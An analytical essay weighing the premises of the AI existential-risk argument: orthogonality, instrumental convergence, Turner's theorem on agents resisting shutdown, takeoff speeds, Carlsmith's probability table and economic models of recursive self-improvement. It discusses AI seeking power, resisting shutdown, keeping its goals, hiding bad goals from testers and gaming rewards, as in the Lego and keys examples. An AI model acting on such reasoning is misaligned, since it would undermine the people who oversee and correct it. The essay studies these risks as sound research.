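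Some philosophers believe that there are objective moral truths and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would become good. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday, and so would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

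Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the standard argument for existential risk relies on two kinds of intelligence. An explosion would have to produce general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of achieving a given goal. They conclude that the argument is unsound, though they accept that badly designed or used AI could do very significant damage without superintelligence.

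Defenders can reply that an AI might question its goal and still keep it. As Bostrom points out, an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. An AI that wants paperclips can foresee that there will be fewer of them if it stops wanting them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees benevolence, but it doesn't show that reflection would never change an AI's goals. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child because they expect to value the child later in a way they don't yet.

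The orthogonality thesis can't establish E4, because it shows only that misaligned goals are possible. To show that they are likely, we have to look at how engineers make AI.

Thorstad discusses three ways this can go wrong. First, engineers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top when it let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall. Second, an AI may learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Third, engineers may fail to notice a bad goal, particularly if the AI has a reason to hide it.

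Thorstad accepts that all three will happen to some degree but doubts that they will reach the scale E4 requires. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or want something else so much that this hardly mattered. He notes that many of the examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, which he admits is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

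The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a much more capable AI would do. As Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a sophisticated system with bad objectives would also know which behaviour people were looking for in a test. The attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents showed that misbehaviour is no longer limited to cases like the Lego bricks. Such misbehaviour is still far from wanting to disempower humanity, so although the mild form of E4 is close to certain, the form the argument needs is unproven.

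### From goals to power

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is meant to explain why an AI with badly misaligned goals would seek power over us, even if its only final goal were to calculate digits of pi. He argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

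Bostrom credits the idea to Omohundro, whom Hawking cited when he compared humans to ants. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected them to appear in advanced AI unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, because few people have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps them get most of the things they want.

An AI with a modest goal may still want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if using more resources had no downside for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

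Thorstad objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and not pursue it. It might also pursue some power without coming close to permanently disempowering humanity, just as most people want a monthly salary but very few try to take over the world.

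Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments like Bostrom's assume that survival and resources "promote" an agent's goals, so they need an account of what promoting a goal is. It might mean making success more probable, but then the account has to specify the baseline for comparison.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence. In a simplified version of their theorem, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room, where it can stay forever in whichever of two places it prefers. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, a patient agent does best by entering the room. Turner and his colleagues proved more generally that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards,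 the best choice tends to be the one that leaves more options open. An agent that is off has no options, so they concluded that most agents of this kind would resist being switched off.

Thorstad tests this reasoning with a thought experiment. Replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a sealed network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best final state is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, which would easily solve the danger. If we think a clever agent would avoid Dreamland anyway, we are admitting that counting states is a poor way to predict its behavior. Engineers also don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. The theorem is about most of the goals an AI could have, while E5 depends on the goals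 that training is likely to produce.

An AI that seeks power also has to be able to get it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions a system can actually carry out. A brilliant AI that needs a new weapon may have to wait for experiments that intelligence can't speed up, such as growing a cell culture. In the paper's simulation of learning by testing hypotheses, an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they are on a computer, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. This result mostly follows from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. The assumption is reasonable for much of biology and engineering, but far less so for hacking, where an AI can try thousands of things in an afternoon.

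In a seldom-quoted qualification, Bostrom limits his case for unlimited acquisition to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He writes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and he admits that we don't fully understand how such agents would behave. E5 is therefore easier to defend if one system gets far ahead of all the others, which an explosion might bring about.

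### What the explosion contributes

We can now apply the removal test to E2 and E3. If we remove E3, AI research speeds up for a time and then slows down, perhaps when AI is only slightly better than people. If we remove E2, we lose E3 too, because there is no acceleration to continue. In both cases the conclusion no longer follows as it stands, because the remaining premises don't imply that AI will become far more capable than people. An intelligence explosion also leaves people little time to correct mistakes, and it may put one system far ahead of the rest. To repair the argument, we have to find another source for each of these three effects or show that the argument doesn't need it.

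Superintelligence is the easiest to get without an intelligence explosion. Human engineers could build it over several decades, with or without AI tools, if progress doesn't stall first. Carlsmith's argument requires less than AI that beats us at nearly everything. It is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, and that can also plan and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

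The shortage of time is harder to replace. It could come from a sudden jump in ability that isn't caused by AI doing research. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such a jump to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one more, but adding a little uranium can raise that number slightly above one, and then the reaction runs away. They suspect that something similar happened to our ancestors, since a human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times larger. But that is a single example that unfolded over a very long time, and they admit that nobody knows whether AI is close to such a threshold.

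We could also have plenty of time and waste it. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and give us warnings, but he doesn't think we can rely on these. If engineers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. If safe AI costs more or does less, companies that insist on it may fall behind those that don't. But he also points out that people have sometimes held back from a technology after a scare or on moral grounds, as with nuclear power and human cloning. A slower pace makes this sort of response more likely to succeed. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that a gradual transition will probably turn out better but isn't safer in every respect.

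The hardest thing to replace is one system's lead over all the others. A company might get a lead from a secret discovery or from far more computing power, but if progress were slow, its rivals would have years to catch up. The alternative is to argue that no single system needs a lead. Carlsmith suggests that many systems could each seize a little power, without coordinating, until the total was catastrophic. That is possible, but AI systems with different goals might get in each other's way, and people could use the systems they trust against the rest.

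### Slow takeoff, and a book that claims not to need speed

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual transition, or "slow takeoff". In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that before anyone can build an overwhelmingly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. Even that AI would transform the economy and the balance of military power. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world already full of nearly comparable systems, so no single project would go from obscurity to world domination in a week.

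Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defines it as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. That first doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy now. One-year doublings could follow soon afterwards, so a slow takeoff could include an intelligence explosion in its later stages. Christiano doesn't dispute that AI progress will accelerate, only that the takeoff would be abrupt and that one project would be far ahead. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

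Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a gradual transition could still end badly. In one scenario, people slowly lose influence over a world run by AI. In another, AI systems that seek influence become part of everything we depend on and then fail together. Carlsmith cites the second scenario as a catastrophe that no single system causes. That scenario requires misaligned goals and people failing to remove these systems while they still could, but it doesn't require E2 or E3.

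Yudkowsky expects a much faster transition than Christiano does, but he and Soares write that their case does not depend on a fast one. It requires only that AI keep getting better at "predicting and steering the world" until it surpasses us. They think an AI that rapidly improves itself is fairly likely, but they use the possibility mainly as a reason to act soon, since we might get little warning.

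By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, the argument passes the removal test. They still need superintelligence, but they claim only that *if* anyone builds it, everyone dies. Because the claim is conditional, they can leave open when and how superintelligence will arrive, but the whole conclusion then rests on E4, E5 and E6. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that they leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The third matters much more if AI improves slowly, because Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to show that decades of work on increasingly capable systems would not teach anybody how to make a safe one.

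### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith makes his uncertainty more explicit than the others do. He gives each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities together. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% |
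| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the beginning that the figures were unstable. When he used low or high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

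The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks a perfectly safe system would be very hard to build, but one safe enough for the situations it will actually encounter might not be, especially since testing should expose many faults. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

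Carlsmith's premises neither include nor rule out an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff or one dominant system. His 40% for the fifth premise covers futures with and without an explosion, and he writes that the damage is less certain to grow into full disempowerment if AI progresses slowly. If an explosion were impossible, his argument would still hold, but his estimate should probably fall. He doesn't say by how much. If the fifth figure dropped from 40% to 20%, for example, his overall estimate would be about 2.6%.

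Readers can change the other figures in the same way. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has already settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, and the remaining four then give just under 10%.

### What can go wrong when we multiply

When the premises' probabilities are multiplied, the result can depend on how the author divided up the argument. People are reluctant to call anything 99% certain, so each extra premise tends to push the total down. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%, even if the twelve are just the original six each split in two. To guard against this, Carlsmith wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which comes to about 4.6%. Its agreement with his longer version offers only limited reassurance, because he deliberately kept the two consistent.

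Readers can also easily forget that each figure assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for permanent disempowerment applies to a world in which AI has already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who forgot this might replace it in the table with the probability of disempowerment as estimated from today, which is 5.4%. The total would then fall to 0.7%, because the reader would have counted the doubts about the first four premises twice.

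The conclusion may also be true even if some premises are false. An AI might escape before anyone decides to deploy it, or do great harm without meeting Carlsmith's definition of a powerful planner. So Carlsmith treats his 5% estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* contains a deeper complaint, similar to one Soares had made. The reviewer thinks Carlsmith's list leads people to ask what must go wrong for disaster to happen, when they could also ask what must go right for us to be safe. Suppose safety requires engineers to find a reliable method, every leading company to use it, and nobody else to build a dangerous system without it. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of safety is about 51%. Either outcome will tend to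 look unlikely if we split it into steps. Carlsmith did restate his premises in positive terms, but as separate chances to escape disaster, so he still got 95% for safety.

Separating the premises is still useful because a single guess, as Carlsmith notes, can hide how many things have to happen. But it would be a mistake to give E1 to E6 six separate probabilities and multiply them, because E3 can't be true unless E2 is, and people are much more likely to run out of time, as E6 requires, if an explosion is under way. Even a calculation that accounted for this would give only the probability of the explosion route, leaving out superintelligence that human engineers built over fifty years.

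## Checking on paper whether AI research can keep accelerating

Premises E2 and E3 are claims about growth, so we can partly check them with mathematics. Economists have long modelled how research effort turns into progress, and several have recently applied their models to AI that does its own research. The models show what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion to happen, but they can't show that one will.

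### One equation, three futures

Let A stand for an AI's capability on some scale. The simplest model of feedback makes the speed of improvement depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much a more capable AI speeds things up. If r = 1, an AI that is twice as capable gains capability twice as fast, so its percentage growth stays the same. As the AI improves, percentage growth rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

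Suppose that A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year. Capability then grows as follows:

| Years elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three cases are hard to tell apart. After four years, the third is more than 160 times as high as the first. It becomes infinite at year five, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

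With r = 1, each doubling of AI capability takes about 8.3 months. With r = 1.2, the first takes 7.8 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8, the first takes 8.9 months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. So in this model E2 is true only if r is above 1, and E3 is true only if r stays above 1 until AI is far more capable than humans. Even with r = 0.8, AI becomes 32 times as capable in five years.

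People who use the equation usually claim only that it fits for a while, and hardly anyone expects a real machine to reach infinity. Ord compares the curve to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but stops fitting as the process nears some limit.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how ideas drive economic growth. In the form that Ord uses, it is:

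dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 62% faster. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is positive, percentage growth slows down when the number of researchers stays the same, so steady growth requires more and more researchers.

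AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. If C is the computing power available, the amount of research labour is L = CA, since a program that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation we started with, and r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

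If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which on its own would make growth 62% faster. But ideas are also harder to find, which on its own would make growth 29% slower. Together, the two effects raise the growth rate by 15%, and r = 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, the slowing effect is larger, so the growth rate falls by 13%, and r = 0.8.

Papers on this subject define r differently. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and several other works use r for λ/β, which is 1.4 and about 0.78 in the two examples above. The threshold is 1 either way, so both definitions give the same answer on whether growth accelerates, but a 1.4 under one definition isn't comparable with a 1.2 under the other. Here r always means the exponent, and λ/β is called the *returns to research*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*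 explains that these returns are 1 if doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Research at an AI company involves more than one feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extend the threshold to cover several. They measure each link by how much a 1% increase in one quantity raises the next, multiply the links around each loop, and add up the loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability produces 0.8% more improvements. This loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the total, which is less than either link alone.

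### How short can a generation get?

In these equations AI improves continuously. In practice, a company designs, trains and tests a model before using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

In the earlier example, AI doubles in capability each generation, and each generation takes half as long as the one before. All the generations fit into two years only because the time for each one shrinks towards zero. The tenth would have to be developed in about 17 hours, and the twentieth in a minute.

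Ord proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into that time, and the gains must add up to more than any finite total. The gains can be small and can even shrink. But if every generation takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation adds. Even generation times that shrink towards zero may not shrink fast enough. If the first generation took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand generations would fit into about seven and a half years, but infinitely many would not fit into any finite period.

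Some improvement loops in AI research are already very short. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a fixed model in seconds. But designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, and thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

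The usual equation, which sets dA/dt equal to a power of A, leaves out growth that eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. Capability grows this way if dA/dt equals A log A. In continuous models this happens only in a narrow band of cases, but accelerating growth normally takes this form once generations have a minimum length. An observer who saw capability grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would therefore be wrong to conclude that it was heading for a singularity.

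This weakens E3 less than it may seem to, because E3 requires AI to get far beyond us, not to become infinitely capable. Suppose the generation time in the example stopped falling at one week. Acceleration would end, but capability would still double every week and grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Ord sketches a similar course, in which growth accelerates to a very fast exponential rate and later levels off. He also warns that making research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year, even with no further acceleration.

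We can no longer point to the infinite curve as proof that AI will end up far more intelligent than us, because that depends on where growth levels off. Growth might level off near the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier if silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can't be improved further.

### More efficient or more intelligent?

The derivation from Jones's model has a gap. A was a measure of efficiency, so the number of AI researchers a company can run explodes, but each of them might be no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion". He regards it as a lower limit on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at work whose quality nobody can score automatically. Cunningham and colleagues similarly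 consider an AI that keeps getting better at optimising AI systems without improving much at anything else, which would not be enough for E3.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses part of this gap. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer-science students working together would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the research tasks it can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform.

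With computing power and human staff fixed, an explosion requires both of these:

- Efficiency: λη/β > 1
- Capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

As before, λ stands for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. A 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. Finally, σ measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for a shortage of work on another. In this model, σ lies between 0, where extra work can't make up for the shortage at all, and 1.

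Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for falling short on the other. If AI gets more efficient but learns no new tasks, the work that only people can do limits the pace of research. If it learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, a company has to spread the same computing power over more and more jobs. AI never has to automate research completely, though, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

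Tadepalli then estimates both quantities from recent trends. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which puts the first quantity at 1.07, just above the threshold. For the second, Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and gets 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

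The 49% is the share of simulations that passed, given input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli makes clear that it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. News of AI mastering harder tasks may therefore concern the condition that is less in doubt.

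### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. His other four are reasons to expect growth to slow.

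Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easy ones first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects an AI researcher to have the same problem because it would be looking for the same ideas.

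A single bottleneck can also hold up everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some parts of AI development, such as mining materials and building chip factories, will probably be hard to make thousands of times faster.

Hardware progress also faces physical limits. When Thorstad was writing, the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same space takes more energy and produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

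The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing hardware improves. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can make sense of that claim.

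This last argument is weaker than the others, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Ord explains that when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. But if intelligence has no natural scale, defenders of the explosion can't simply assert that it will grow exponentially either.

Thorstad also examines the arguments other philosophers have given for sustained growth. Chalmers claims that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, whose abilities he takes to have been only slightly greater than an average person's, helped to produce the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of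 computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. His objection seems right, because one example from the 1930s and 1940s is not enough to support E3.

### Do harder ideas prevent an explosion?

The semiconductor figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Productivity in chip research fell by about 6.8% a year. Across the American economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and growth continued only because research effort rose 23-fold.

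For chips, these numbers don't rule out an intelligence explosion. While research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, chip density rose by about 35% a year. The industry's research effort therefore had to grow only about a fifth as fast as chip density, which puts the returns to research at roughly 5. If AI running on those chips had been doing the research, the supply of researchers could have grown along with the chips, far faster than the harder ideas required. This shows that ideas can get much harder to find while the returns stay well above 1, but not that an explosion in hardware was ever possible, because chip research also needs factories and equipment.

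Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, make a broader version of this reply. Standard growth models assume that ideas get harder to find, but still predict accelerating growth if AI can do the work of researchers and some of the proceeds go into running more AI. In the equation above, C would then rise too, instead of staying fixed. Epoch AI repeats the argument and adds that acceleration is much easier when hardware and software improve together than when only software improves.

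Thorstad answers that diminishing returns were only one of his five reasons, and that he never called them decisive. He also distinguishes the claim he disputes from claims about the economy, which he finds highly contentious but worth serious consideration. An economy could grow much faster without producing a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. This distinction is fair, so Erdil and Besiroglu haven't established E3. But they do show that we can't dismiss E2 just because ideas get harder to find. We also have to know how fast they get harder to find compared with how fast the supply of researchers grows.

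The economists' estimates of this are close enough to the threshold that they haven't settled the debate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who assume that AI has fully automated AI research, put the returns for AI software between 1 and 4, which would favour acceleration. The table shows this and other estimates. The figure for the whole economy comes from Epoch AI, and Tadepalli collected the others.

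| Field of research | Returns to research (λ/β) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI software generally (Eth and Davidson) | no central figure | 1 to 4 |

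The chess estimate has the best data, because developers of the open-source program Stockfish record how many tests they run and how much each change improves the program. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, Epoch AI's researchers had only one average growth rate each, and they measured effort by how many people had published relevant papers. Their median estimates for all four were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. They give more weight to the chess estimate, which is just below 1, and conclude that the evidence for an explosion through software alone isn't strong.

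All these estimates describe the past, so they are open to the same objection as Chalmers's example. Returns of 1.89 in the early years of language models don't show that returns will stay above 1 while AI improves a thousandfold. Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad on this point, since measuring part of the curve can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the shape of the whole curve.

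Davidson also co-wrote *Rebooting the singularity*, a direct reply to sceptics such as Thorstad. It defends the possibility of strong growth, but also distinguishes a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which is easier to defend and, according to the paper, nearly as worrying for AI safety. The paper seems right about the danger, given what even a tenfold speed-up would do. But the weaker version leaves out part of E3, so the AI's superiority over us would need another explanation.

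In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that two copies of an AI are not like two researchers, because people bring different training and ideas while copies have the same blind spots. Davidson's co-author imagined a talented engineer called Ava and replied that copies of her could retrain and specialise, while a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to settle for worse ones. The critic granted that a few extra Avas would help about as much as expected but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory". They were disagreeing about λ in the equation. If copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, estimates based on human researchers make an explosion look too likely.

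### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

So far the model has included only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which take a lot of computing power. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more computers for experiments than before, the researchers might choose experiments so carefully that they learned far more from each one, or they might have to wait a long time to test their good ideas.

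Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which here measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in research. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer of the two eventually holds back progress. At zero, adding researchers without adding computing power produces no extra progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to an explosion in software alone, with hardware fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ is greater than β. If it is 1, only part of the extra labour's effect counts, so λ has to be larger. If it is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate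 even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Some of these companies were founded partway through, so they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If its relative price falls by 1% and companies respond by using more than 1% more of it per employee, the elasticity is above 1.

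In the baseline version, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily substitute for computing power. The second version accounts for the growing size of the best models. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a very large one, so progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to full size. More efficient software doesn't increase that number, because the models and the experiments grow in proportion. The elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

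So the same 27 observations suggest either that a compute bottleneck hardly matters or that it would stop a software explosion. Based on the data alone, I wouldn't put much weight on either figure, because Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research.

Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. The baseline has better data, but they point out a problem with it too. If the baseline were correct, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

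Even with a bottleneck of this kind, a company with few researchers and many idle computers would speed up its research by adding AI labour, until all the computers were in use. But the bottleneck would undermine the estimates in the table above, because returns above 1 lead to a software explosion only if AI labour can keep replacing computing power.

### What someone would have to measure

The most useful number to know would be how fast AI companies are making their models more efficient. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the two conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. The rate has to be measured by how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company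 can afford to run.

Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate that the current figure is 9%.

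Company accounts from past years may never settle whether limited computing power would hold back AI research, because companies hired people and bought computers at the same time. A company could separate the two effects by giving similar teams of AI researchers different amounts of computing power, then varying the number of researchers while keeping computing power fixed, and comparing how much each team improves a model. The results would be more informative if the company then tested the improvements on a full-size model, because that is where the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's estimate differ.

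Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If these times stopped falling, that would rule out growth without limit, but not very fast growth. He also warns that small differences near the threshold lead to completely different futures, while measurements of AI capability are rough. In the worked example, capability after one year is 2.5 if r is 0.8 and 3.1 if r is 1.2, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide.

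## Checking the same premise against measured AI research

By December 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the companies that build it, and progress at one of them had roughly doubled in speed. People still chose most of the problems to work on. E1 is therefore partly true. There is some evidence for E2, but most of it comes from a single company, which has kept the most informative parts secret.

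Testing E1 means finding out which parts of AI research a model can do alone, while testing E2 means showing that the pace keeps rising because of AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, explain why evidence for E1 doesn't settle E2. They distinguish an AI agent from its "improver", meaning whatever proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. If a company retrains a coding model every month by the same recipe, the model may keep writing better code without the recipe becoming more effective at improving it.

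### Tasks that come with a score

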